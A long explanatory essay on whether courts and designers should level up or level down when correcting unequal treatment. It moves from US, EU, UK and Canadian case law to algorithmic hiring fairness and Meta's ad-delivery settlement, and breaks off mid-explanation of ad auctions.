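When a court finds that a law or an employer has treated two groups unequally, it still has to decide how to make their treatment equal. If widows get a pension and widowers don't, the court can extend the pension to widowers or withdraw it from widows. Either order satisfies formal equality, the principle that like cases should get like treatment. Formal equality compares the groups only with each other, so it doesn't determine the level of treatment, just as a gap metric doesn't. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that how to accomplish equality "is a matter on which the Constitution is silent."

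Sometimes only one remedy is possible. Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, gives the example of women kept off juries. A court can't fix that by keeping men off as well, because then there would be no juries. In other cases, either remedy would hurt someone. Alabama once required husbands, but not wives, to pay alimony. Ending the duty would have hurt wives who needed support, and extending it would have hurt wives who earned more than their husbands.

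### Closed schools and closed swimming pools

In June 1959 a federal appeals court ordered immediate steps to open the white high school in Prince Edward County, Virginia, to all students. The county's supervisors responded by refusing to levy school taxes, and the public schools closed. A private foundation opened schools for white children, and from 1960 the state and county gave each of its pupils $225 or $250 in grants. Black children in the county had no formal education from 1959 to 1963.

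In *Griffin v. County School Board of Prince Edward County* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the county denied Black children equal protection of the laws by closing its public schools to everyone while still using public money to help white children go to school. The Court added that the district judge could make the county supervisors levy taxes to reopen the schools. Two justices disagreed that federal courts had the power to order a reopening.

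The Court reached the opposite result for swimming pools. Jackson, Mississippi, had run four pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After a court declared the city's segregation unlawful in 1962, Jackson integrated its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo, but closed four pools and gave up its lease on the fifth. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the closures by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Constitution doesn't require a city to have pools and that Jackson now treated both races alike. It distinguished the Virginia case because it saw no evidence that the city was helping to run or fund private pools. However, the YMCA had taken back the leased pool and appeared to admit only white swimmers.

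The majority also held that the council's motives were not grounds for striking down the closures. It thought motives too hard to establish, and noted that a council could pass the same measure again for a better reason. Eisenberg's encyclopedia entry *Palmer v. Thompson* (1986) notes that decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined this part of the ruling. Huq thinks the racial motive was the real problem in Jackson. If closing a service were suspect in itself, a city could never drop a service it had offered, and would face what he calls a "one-way fiscal ratchet".

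### Suing when a win brings no money

A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which requires an injury that the court can remedy. If the remedy is to withdraw the benefit, a plaintiff who wins still gets nothing and so might seem to lack standing.

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this question in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984). Until 1977, wives and widows got Social Security benefits on their husbands' records automatically, while husbands and widowers had to show that their wives had provided half their support. After the Court struck down this test for widowers, Congress dropped it for husbands too. To limit the cost, it also began subtracting recipients' government pensions from these benefits. For five years, it exempted people who would have qualified under the old rules, so only men had to prove dependency to use the exemption. Congress also specified that nobody would get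 the exemption if a court found it unlawful.

Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, qualified for $153.30 a month, but his $573 pension reduced that to zero. Under the fallback clause, if he won, women would lose the exemption and he would still get nothing. The trial judge called the clause "an adroit attempt to discourage the bringing of an action by destroying standing".

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mathews had standing. His injury was the unequal treatment itself, which can stigmatize people as less worthy members of the community, and taking the exemption away from women would end that injury. But Mathews lost on the merits, because the justices upheld the exemption as a protection for people who had planned their retirement around the old law. The case established that withdrawing a benefit can count as a remedy, even though the Court didn't withdraw one.

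### A favorable citizenship rule, withdrawn

In *Morales-Santana*, the Court withdrew a benefit. A child born abroad to one American and one foreign parent is a US citizen at birth only if the American parent had spent enough time in the United States before the birth. When Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962, the general rule required ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14, but an unmarried American mother needed only one year. His father, who was American and unmarried at the time, had left Puerto Rico 20 days too soon to meet the general rule. Decades later, facing deportation, the son argued that the law should have treated his father the same as an unmarried mother.

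The Court agreed that the law discriminated. It traced the difference to an old assumption that unmarried fathers have little to do with their children. But it refused to make Morales-Santana a citizen. Congress had by then cut the general requirement from ten years to five, so the options for future cases were as follows.

| Years required in the United States | Unmarried mother | Unmarried father | Married parent |
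|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Extend the one-year rule to unmarried fathers | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Extend it to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Withdraw it | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Extending the exception only to unmarried fathers would have put the children of married parents at a disadvantage, which the Court thought Congress could not have wanted. Extending it to everyone would have turned a narrow exception into the general rule. The Court therefore chose to withdraw the benefit. It asked what Congress would have done had it known the law was unconstitutional, considering how committed Congress was to the general rule and how much an extension would disrupt the rest of the law.

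The justices acknowledged that extension is the usual remedy. In earlier cases, Congress had given a benefit generally and excluded one group, so striking out the exclusion extended the benefit. Here Congress had made an exception that treated one group better than the general rule did, so striking out the exception removed that group's advantage. The result can therefore depend on how a law is worded. "Every surviving spouse gets a pension, except widowers" and "No surviving spouse gets a pension, except widows" have the same effect until a court strikes out the exception, which gives all surviving spouses a pension under the first law and none under the second. The wording is some evidence of what a legislature cared about, but it may be an accident of drafting.

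The judgment in *Morales-Santana* put the children of American mothers under the five-year rule, and only prospectively. Huq describes a harsher ruling that applied the ten-year rule and covered children already born. The actual remedy still left some future children worse off and Morales-Santana no better off. *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, objects that the government had defended the one-year rule partly as a way to prevent children from being born stateless.

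The Court hasn't been consistent since. In a 2020 case, political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to cellphones challenged a law that allowed such calls only for collecting debts owed to or backed by the government. The Court struck down that exception, so the debt collectors had to stop and the consultants still couldn't call. The same year, it rejected a Montana court's decision to end a scholarship program for all private schools rather than include religious ones. Huq finds it hard to explain this pattern without referring to the justices' own policy preferences.

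### A law that forbids leveling down

Congress can make this choice in advance, as it did for wages in the *Equal Pay Act* of 1963 (U.S. Department of Labor text). Under the Act, an employer who has been paying men and women unequally for equal work may not reduce any employee's wage rate in order to comply. If men earn $30 an hour and women earn $26 for the same job, the employer must raise the women's wage to $30.

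An employer can't preserve the old difference for existing staff either. Corning Glass Works had paid its male night inspectors more than its female day inspectors. In 1969 it gave both jobs the same basic rate, but kept a higher "red circle" rate for some existing employees. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the higher rate perpetuated the discrimination. Employers subject to the Equal Pay Act therefore can't comply by cutting the men's pay or by waiting for the better-paid men to retire.

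The Equal Pay Act's rule is consistent with *Morales-Santana*, where the Court tried to infer what Congress would have wanted. Congress wrote its choice into the Equal Pay Act, and employers would pay most of the cost.

### The European rule

The question also first arose over wages in European Union law. Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, sued the Belgian airline Sabena for paying her less than male cabin stewards. In her second case, in 1976, the European Court of Justice ruled that workers could enforce the treaty's equal pay article in national courts. It dismissed the objection that employers might comply without raising the lower wage, because the article belonged to a part of the treaty meant to improve working conditions.

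That reasoning seemed to exclude leveling down, but later cases on pensions allowed it. In the *Barber* case of May 17, 1990, the same court ruled that company pensions count as pay. Many British pension schemes let women retire at 60 and men at 65, and companies responded to the ruling by raising the women's age. Cicutti reports in *Women take pension fight to Europe* that female employees at Avdel, one of these companies, said they could lose up to 20% of their pensions if they retired at the age in their original contracts.

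The women's challenge led to the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Smith and Others v Avdel Systems Limited* (1994), which made the pension age depend on when the work was done.

| When the employee did the work | Pension age for women | Pension age for men |
|---|---|---|
| Before the *Barber* ruling | 60 | 65 |
| Between *Barber* and Avdel's change in 1991 | 60 | 60 |
| After the change | 65 | 65 |

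The middle row shows the rule EU courts still use. Once the duty of equal treatment applies, the disadvantaged group gets whatever the favored group has, until the employer or legislature takes steps to restore equality. After that, the benefit can be lower for everyone. In *Coloroll*, another pension case from 1994, the European Court of Justice confirmed both parts of the rule. In *Van den Akker*, it explained that the treaty requires equal pay for the same work but doesn't set a level of pay.

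The pension rulings were strict about timing. Under *Van den Akker*, a scheme that had adopted a single retirement age couldn't keep a lower one for women, even for those who had chosen it before *Barber*, whereas *Heckler v. Mathews* let Congress protect people's retirement plans for five years. European employers also can't level down retroactively. The supermarket chain Safeway announced a common pension age of 65 in 1991 but formally amended its scheme only in 1996. Shoosmiths' *Safeway v Newton CJEU rules retrospective levelling down is not permitted* explains that such an amendment takes effect only from its own date, even if the scheme's rules and national law would allow backdating. It adds that a serious threat to a scheme's finances might in theory justify an exception.

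The same rule applies outside pensions. In *Milkova* (2017), the Court considered a Bulgarian law that protected employees with certain disabilities from dismissal, but not civil servants with the same disabilities. It ruled that if the national court found the two groups comparable, the protection would have to cover civil servants as well until the law changed.

A court may require a benefit to be extended only until the legislature changes the law, as in *Cresco* (2019). Austria gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. According to the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* in the case, members who worked that day in effect got double pay. Markus Achatzi, who belonged to none of the four churches, claimed the extra pay for working on Good Friday in 2015. According to the Court's press release on its *Judgment in Case C-193/17 Cresco Investigation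 GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019), private employers had to give their other employees the holiday too, subject to certain conditions, until Austria amended its law. McCrea (2019) notes that the duty to extend a benefit applies only if there is "a valid point of reference", meaning an existing arrangement that the court can apply to the disadvantaged group. In *Cresco*, that arrangement was the paid holiday.

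The ruling came on January 22, 2019. Austria's parliament repealed the Good Friday provision in February (Eichmeyer and Andréewitch, 2019). The church members lost their fourteenth public holiday and were left with the same 13 as other employees, who gained no lasting extra holiday.

### Car insurance and women's lost advantage

In 2011 the European Court of Justice took away an advantage women had in car insurance. Women, especially young women, had often paid less because they made fewer or cheaper claims. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries keep exceptions indefinitely where statistics showed different risks. In a case brought by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, the Court struck out the exceptions with effect from December 21, 2012.

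Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female drivers and charges each group its average cost, which is €600 a year for men and €400 for women. If it switches to a common premium and needs the same total income, it will charge everyone €500, which transfers €100 a year from each woman to each man. Women could also gain from the ruling where the old rates had counted against them. Annuities had often paid women less per year because women live longer on average.

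Women's cheaper car insurance counted as favorable treatment only if men and women were in comparable positions. An insurer could argue that a man and a woman with different expected costs are not, but the Court relied on the directive's premise that they are. The ruling didn't guarantee equal average premiums, because insurers could still set prices by other risk factors, such as mileage or the type of car.

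### Leaving the choice to the legislature

A court can also identify the inequality and let lawmakers decide how to end it. After the September 11 attacks, Britain allowed the indefinite detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects it couldn't deport, but not of British suspects. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, declared the law incompatible with human rights, partly because it discriminated by nationality, but the declaration didn't change the law or free anyone.

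Parliament could have ended detention for foreigners or extended it to British citizens. Instead, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags on suspects of any nationality. Foreign suspects were treated less severely than before, while British suspects faced new restrictions.

Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the case, quoted an argument that the American justice Robert Jackson made in 1949. Jackson thought the best protection against arbitrary government was to make officials impose on everyone the rules they want to impose on a minority, because voters will then resist harsh ones. His argument supports sharing burdens even when this doesn't directly help the minority. It works only if the majority notices the burden and has the power to remove it.

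Canada's Supreme Court set out its approach in *Schachter v. Canada* (1992). Canadian law gave adoptive parents 15 weeks of benefits to care for a new child, and Shalom Schachter, a biological father, couldn't claim them. A trial judge extended the benefits to parents like him. While the government was appealing, Parliament gave both kinds of parents ten weeks. Adoptive parents lost five weeks and biological parents gained ten, so the change combined leveling up with leveling down.

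The Supreme Court decided that the trial judge had gone too far in extending the benefit to biological parents. Judges may extend a benefit only when it is clear exactly what to add and the addition won't intrude too much on the legislature's budget and aims. Biological parents greatly outnumbered adoptive parents, so including them would have created a much larger program than the one Parliament had chosen. The Court would have struck down the law but delayed the ruling's effect, so that adoptive parents kept their benefits while Parliament chose a remedy.

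### When withdrawal repeats the insult

Brake argues that courts have been too willing to treat extending a benefit and withdrawing it as interchangeable. One of her examples is Elisa Cazares, the top student in her year at a high school on the Tohono O'Odham reservation in Arizona, who became pregnant at 15. The school refused to admit her to the National Honor Society because she was pregnant, unmarried and not living with the child's father. A federal court found sex discrimination and ordered the school to include her in the induction ceremony. The school instead canceled the ceremony and left the society.

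The cancellation treated every student the same, but Brake thinks it may have stigmatized Cazares more than her exclusion did, because the school preferred honoring nobody to honoring her. It also gave the other students a reason to blame her. Such stigma is an expressive harm, which an act causes by publicly marking some people as inferior, apart from any money or service they lose. Brake thinks courts should ask what a withdrawal expresses in its social setting and whether it is compatible with equal concern for everyone affected.

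Justice White had used similar reasoning in his *Palmer* dissent, writing that closing the pools expressed an official policy that Black people were "unfit to associate with whites". Justice Blackmun, who voted with the majority, considered this speculation, since Jackson had kept every other facility open to both races. Their disagreement points to a weakness in Brake's test, because judges can disagree about the message of the same closure.

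The test works better when an organization clearly valued a benefit until it had to share it, as Cazares's school did. In *Morales-Santana*, by contrast, the one-year rule was based on a stereotype about mothers and fathers. Withdrawing it ended an official insult but did little to help a man facing deportation. The difference between the cases supports Brake's view that context matters.

Sandra Fredman, a legal scholar at Oxford, defends a broader ideal called substantive equality, which concerns people's actual circumstances as well as consistent treatment. Fredman gives it four aims: to redress disadvantage, counter stigma and stereotyping, strengthen people's voice and participation, and accommodate difference through structural change. Closing Jackson's pools satisfied formal equality but failed by these standards, since Black residents had fewer places to swim and the races stayed apart.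 Substantive equality doesn't always favor extending a benefit, however. If a benefit mostly goes to well-off people, extending it to the rest of them could use up money that would do more for disadvantaged people elsewhere.

### Public money and the power to rewrite laws

Defenders of withdrawal reply that judges shouldn't spend public money or write laws that no legislature passed. The expense at issue in *Heckler v. Mathews* was full spousal benefits for retired civil servants, which Congress estimated could cost $190 million in 1979 alone.

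The objection about rewriting laws applies to withdrawal too. In *Morales-Santana*, the Court imposed a five-year requirement on unmarried mothers that Congress had never voted to apply to them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, had recognized this problem as a professor. In a 1979 article that Huq quotes, she described a court choosing between these remedies as a "short-term surrogate for the legislature".

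A legislature can usually reverse either remedy for the future, so the court's choice mainly determines who is worse off in the meantime and how much pressure lawmakers feel to act. In Austria, extension meant that employers faced giving their whole workforce an extra paid holiday, and parliament changed the law within weeks. Withdrawal in *Morales-Santana* disadvantaged children born abroad, and Huq doubts that Congress would hurry to help a group without representation or a wealthy lobby.

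Withdrawal may also discourage people from suing. In the 2020 case about automated calls, Justice Gorsuch asked why anyone would fight for years if "the prize for winning is no relief at all". The appeals judges who dissented in *Palmer* feared that Black residents would hesitate to challenge segregated parks or libraries if they might lose them as a result. The Supreme Court's majority answered, correctly, that Jackson had integrated its other facilities, but people considering lawsuits in other cities still faced that risk.

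### From court orders to algorithms

Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this debate to machine learning. They argue that, besides the direct harm from worse predictions, leveling down by an algorithm can stigmatize people, weaken solidarity between groups and show unequal concern. They also see leveling down as a wasted opportunity to advance substantive equality.

The legal cases support part of this conclusion. A company that designs a hiring program wrote the decision rule, can change it again, and is spending its own money, so the main justifications for withdrawal by a judge, who is correcting someone else's law, don't apply to it. The company's position is closer to that of Avdel or Jackson's city council, whose choices were not good merely because a court tolerated them.

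The argument about stigma is weaker for algorithms. Everyone in Jackson could see the pools had closed, but a patient is unlikely to know that a hospital has changed a cancer program's cutoff. A hidden change can't publicly insult anyone, although it might once it comes to light. But patients who don't know about the change also can't challenge their loss.

Courts also deal mostly with benefits they can order someone to extend. A judge can order an employer to give everybody Good Friday off, but can't order a program to detect 80% of cancers in a group when the available scans allow only 60%. The better-off group's 80% is a benchmark, but reaching it may require better data.

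The European rule fits best where an algorithm responds to something it should ignore, such as a name. In the hiring test described earlier, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only one of the two profiles in 1,396 pairs. An employer could run each application under both names and accept it if the model accepted either version. The applications in those pairs would then succeed under either name, which closes the gap without turning away anyone the model would have accepted. But the employer would need enough interview places, and some of the extra applicants might be unsuited to the job. If places are limited, some applicants who would have been given a place must lose it, and they may sue, as firefighters in New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

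## Legal claims by the group that loses an advantage

When an employer changes a program and a favored group does worse, members of that group may claim that the change itself was discrimination. Most such claims in the US rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, which recognizes two forms. Disparate treatment is treating someone less favorably because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact is using a practice, such as a test, that applies to everyone but excludes one group more than another. An employer can defend against a disparate impact claim, but not a disparate treatment claim, by showing that the practice is job related and necessary for the business. The employer still loses if it refuses an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact.

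Neither a disparate impact claim nor a disparate treatment claim compares a group's results with its own earlier results. Suppose a company's program accepted 80% of Group A and 50% of an equally qualified Group B, and now accepts 65% of each. Group A can't show disparate impact, because the rates are equal. To show disparate treatment, a rejected applicant needs evidence that the company turned her down because she belongs to Group A. The fall from 80% to 65% doesn't prove that, since removing an unfair advantage would cause the same fall.

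A federal appeals court rejected a before-and-after comparison in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). The case concerned the Constitution's equal protection clause, which binds only government bodies. A selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. The court upheld the policy, noting that these students made up 49% of applicants and so still received offers at an above-average rate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but Justice Alito objected that this reasoning would allow deliberate discrimination against any group that remained successful enough.

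### The New Haven firefighters

The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on employers who act to avoid a disparate impact. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenants and seven for captains, and its rules required it to fill each one from the three highest remaining scorers.

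| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion | 17 | 0 | 2 |

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

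The trial judge in *Ricci* ruled for the city, partly because it had discarded everyone's results. Jackson, Mississippi, had won with a similar argument after it closed its swimming pools to everyone. But the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had acted because the high scorers were white, which was disparate treatment even if its intentions were good.

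An employer can justify such an action only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, although the lowest impact ratio was only 0.34. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact, but it didn't have strong evidence of either. The consultants who wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and surveyed them about the job.

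### The ban on adjusting test scores

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also relied on a ban on adjusting employment test scores by race, which Congress added to Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The US Employment Service, a federal agency that referred job seekers to employers, had used an aptitude test on which Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average. To remove the disparity, it ranked applicants only against others of their own race, a practice called race-norming. If scores followed a bell curve, an average Black applicant would rank at the 50th percentile, while a white applicant with the same raw score would rank at the 16th.

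Under *Title 42 § 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, employers may not rescore employment-related tests, apply different cutoffs to them or otherwise change their results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The majority in *Ricci* reasoned that an employer that can't rescore a test by race also can't take the greater step of discarding the test to get a better racial distribution, unless it has the strong evidence described above.

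The ban rules out the separate cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, at least for employment tests and these five characteristics. The ban applies whether the adjustment levels up or down. An employer that lowers Group B's cutoff from 0.50 to 0.38 violates it even if places are unlimited and Group A loses nothing.

The ban can also prevent a correction that would make a test more accurate. If a program scores every woman five points too low because of the managers' ratings it was trained on, adding five points to women's scores would fix the error. But the text of the ban has no exception for accuracy, so it is safer to correct the ratings and retrain the program.

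It isn't clear which programs count as employment-related tests. A timed online exercise probably does, but *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) notes that a program that reads only existing information, such as résumés, might not. The ban also doesn't cover lending or medicine. Even where the ban doesn't apply, separate cutoffs could still be disparate treatment, and other federal laws forbid discrimination in lending and housing.

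### Revising a model before anyone relies on it

Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that employers still have considerable freedom to reduce bias, because paying attention to race isn't always discrimination. For example, employers may advertise a job more widely to attract more diverse applicants. In a 1997 case, an appeals court ruled that white men who had to compete with a larger number of qualified people because of wider recruiting had suffered no harm the law recognizes.

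Kim distinguishes taking back a result from changing a process for the future. New Haven had announced how it would choose its officers, and candidates had prepared for months. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy study materials and pay a neighbor to record them. People who have yet to apply have no similar claim to last year's criteria. The opinion in *Ricci* allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of all races. In 2013 an appeals court applied this distinction to a white employee in Buffalo, New York, who missed a promotion after the city revised its exam. The court held that adopting a new test wasn't the kind of race-based action New Haven had taken, even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results.

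Her other main argument is that there is no single correct model to compare a new one against. Developers choose the training data, the features and the outcome to predict, and several models can be equally accurate while accepting different people. Even a different random sample of the same data can change who is accepted. Rejected applicants therefore can't easily show that they would have been chosen if the designers had ignored race.

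Whether debiasing is lawful depends on the method. Kim thinks an employer may drop supervisors' ratings that undervalue equally productive Black employees, because white employees have no right to the unfair advantage they would lose. She also thinks it is acceptable to change what a model predicts, and cites a healthcare program that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past medical spending to measure illness. Selecting a fixed share of each racial group to enforce demographic parity is probably unlawful. Automatically removing features until the gap between groups is small enough falls between these cases, and is easier to defend if the designers can explain why each removed feature was unreliable or unfair.

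### Objections to Kim's argument

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, considers the use of a race-aware fairness constraint to be disparate treatment that needs a justification. He suggests removing the constraint, running the model again and checking whether a given applicant's result changes. Kim replies that this test treats the unconstrained model, one of many possible models, as the true baseline.

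Kim's reply works better for a new model than for a replacement. A company replacing a program it has used for two years has an obvious baseline, because it can run the old and new versions on the same files. Chance is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because developers can train many models with and without a constraint. If 90 of 100 models trained without the constraint accept an applicant, but only 20 of 100 trained with it do, the constraint has clearly hurt her chances. Sometimes, though, this test would support Kim. When Krco and colleagues repeatedly retrained models using one method, chance largely determined whose decisions changed.

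Under Title VII, a plaintiff can also win by showing that race was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, even if there were other motives. An applicant might argue that adopting the new model was an employment practice motivated partly by race. If the company would have rejected her anyway, it could avoid paying damages but would still have broken the law. Kim notes that courts haven't usually treated diversity policies as discrimination on this basis, and that plaintiffs must still connect the policy to a decision about them.

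*Ricci* supports two readings. Kim emphasizes the firefighters' expectations, but before discussing those expectations, the majority had already called the city's action disparate treatment because of its racial motive. On that second reading, a company that replaces a program solely because too many white applicants passed has the same problem as New Haven, even if nobody had relied on the old program. The passage about test design supports Kim's reading, which is more convincing when the company fixes an identifiable defect than when its only goal is a certain racial distribution.

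Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They pointed to university admissions cases that barred numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. The risk grew in 2023, a year after Kim's article, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court reasoned that when places are limited, giving some applicants an advantage puts others at a disadvantage. The decision weakens any defense of explicit racial preferences, but it doesn't settle whether removing a biased feature counts as a preference.

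### Majority-group plaintiffs after *Ames*

Some federal courts used to require majority-group plaintiffs to also show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said Ohio's youth services department had chosen two less-qualified gay workers over her. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement on June 5, 2025, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

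*Ames* makes claims by a formerly favored group easier to bring, but it doesn't change what counts as discrimination. Most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names. Under *Ames*, a white applicant rejected because of such a preference would now face the same standard of proof as a Black applicant rejected by a model that favored white names.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

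In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. In July, the Education Department rescinded its rule against school policies with unequal effects, ABC News reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, then abandoned disparate impact in discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

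The statute is still in force. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and workers can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII or state law. The National Law Review reports that the opinion requires plaintiffs to prove that a practice is unreasonable. But under Title VII's text, once a plaintiff proves a disparate impact, the employer has to show that the practice is job related and necessary.

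The retreat could make it riskier for employers to change a program because of its racial results. Under *Ricci*, an employer that takes race-based action has to show a strong likelihood of disparate-impact liability. If courts adopt the Justice Department's narrower view of that liability, fewer employers will be able to meet that standard. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

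### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires impact ratios regardless of what federal agencies do. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. The employer must publish the results, including selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

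The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a low one. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 may be sued for disparate impact, but setting separate cutoffs for each group in response may violate Title VII. Illinois and California regulate effects without requiring a ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. In California, rules in force since October 2025 make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases.

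New York's audits can also hide leveling down. For programs that give scores, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. About half of all applicants are above the median by definition, so a gain for one group always appears as a loss for another. If a new version of the program scored everyone ten points lower, the published rates would not change, even if far fewer people reached the employer's cutoff.

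### Positive action in the EU and the UK

European law has similar categories, called direct and indirect discrimination, but it also expressly allows some positive action, which means measures that help a disadvantaged or underrepresented group. The European Court of Justice set the main limits in cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because a man could still be chosen on his individual merits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to appoint a woman over a better-qualified man.

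In *Badeck* (2000), however, the same court let the German state of Hesse guarantee interviews to qualified women in fields where women were underrepresented. A program that invited every qualified woman to an interview might therefore be lawful in the EU, but one that gave women a lower cutoff for the job itself probably wouldn't be.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows an employer to prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the rival and the employer has no general policy of preferring that group. In 2019 an employment tribunal upheld a discrimination claim by Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom Cheshire Police had rejected after he passed an interview. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed as equally qualified, then favored those from underrepresented groups. An employer therefore can't assume that candidates are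 equally qualified because they all cleared a low pass mark.

### Two ways to reach equal rates

Suppose the company's program gives extra points for names common in Group A. Before the next hiring round, the company removes names from the training data, corrects biased ratings and retrains the program, which then accepts 65% of each group. The change is probably lawful in the United States because the company has stopped treating people differently by group. Leaving the program alone would be riskier, since Group B's applicants could sue for disparate treatment. In Europe, the company wouldn't need to rely on the rules on positive action, because it isn't preferring anyone.

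The timing and the goal could change the answer. If the company had promised places under the old program and withdrew them because too many had gone to Group A, the case would resemble *Ricci*. If it trained 50 versions and picked the one with the most equal selection rates, without considering whether that version judged people better, a court might consider that racial balancing.

The company could instead subtract points from everyone in Group A until 65% of each group passes. The acceptance rates would be the same, but the program would mark people down because of their group. If the groups are racial and the program is an employment-related test, the adjustment violates the 1991 ban. Otherwise it is still likely disparate treatment, and in Europe it would probably be direct discrimination.

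Lowering scores is even harder to defend in medicine. A US hospital that takes federal money may not discriminate by race, so white patients would have a strong claim if it deliberately missed more of their cancers to match the miss rate for Black patients. A European hospital couldn't defend this as positive action, because no Black patient would get a better diagnosis.

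## Meta's correction of its advertising delivery

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Justice Department to change how its software distributes housing ads. The correction met its official targets, but outside researchers who tested it found that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

An advertiser on Facebook sets a budget and a target audience, and Meta's software decides which people in that audience see the ad. The ad can reach more of one sex than the other even if the advertiser targets men and women equally. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, explain that companies aiming only at women bid up the price of showing ads to women, so an ad for both sexes wins more auctions for men. The software also favors people who seem likely to find an ad relevant. In an experiment they cite, Facebook showed lumber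 jobs mostly to white men and supermarket cashier jobs disproportionately to women.

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, alleging that the company's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), filed the same day, required Meta to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing ads and pay a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Act at the time. Meta denied wrongdoing and, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, also disputed whether the Act applied to the alleged conduct. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads.

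### What the system measures

An impression is one showing of an ad. For each housing ad, the system compares a group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience, which consists of the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For sex, the formula is

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|)

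In an example from Imana and colleagues, half the eligible audience are men and half are women, but men get 0.4 of the impressions and women get 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the formula adds the differences for four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta doesn't store its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

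The eligible shares weight each person by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days. Suppose an audience has 500 men who saw 200 ads each and 500 women who saw 300 each. The eligible shares are then 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, so an ad with 40% of its impressions going to men has a variance of zero, even though men are half the audience. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US nonprofit Upturn, recommends setting goals that don't depend on past delivery.

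The system reduces the variance by changing bids. Ads compete in an automatic auction for each opening on a user's screen, and Meta ranks them by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

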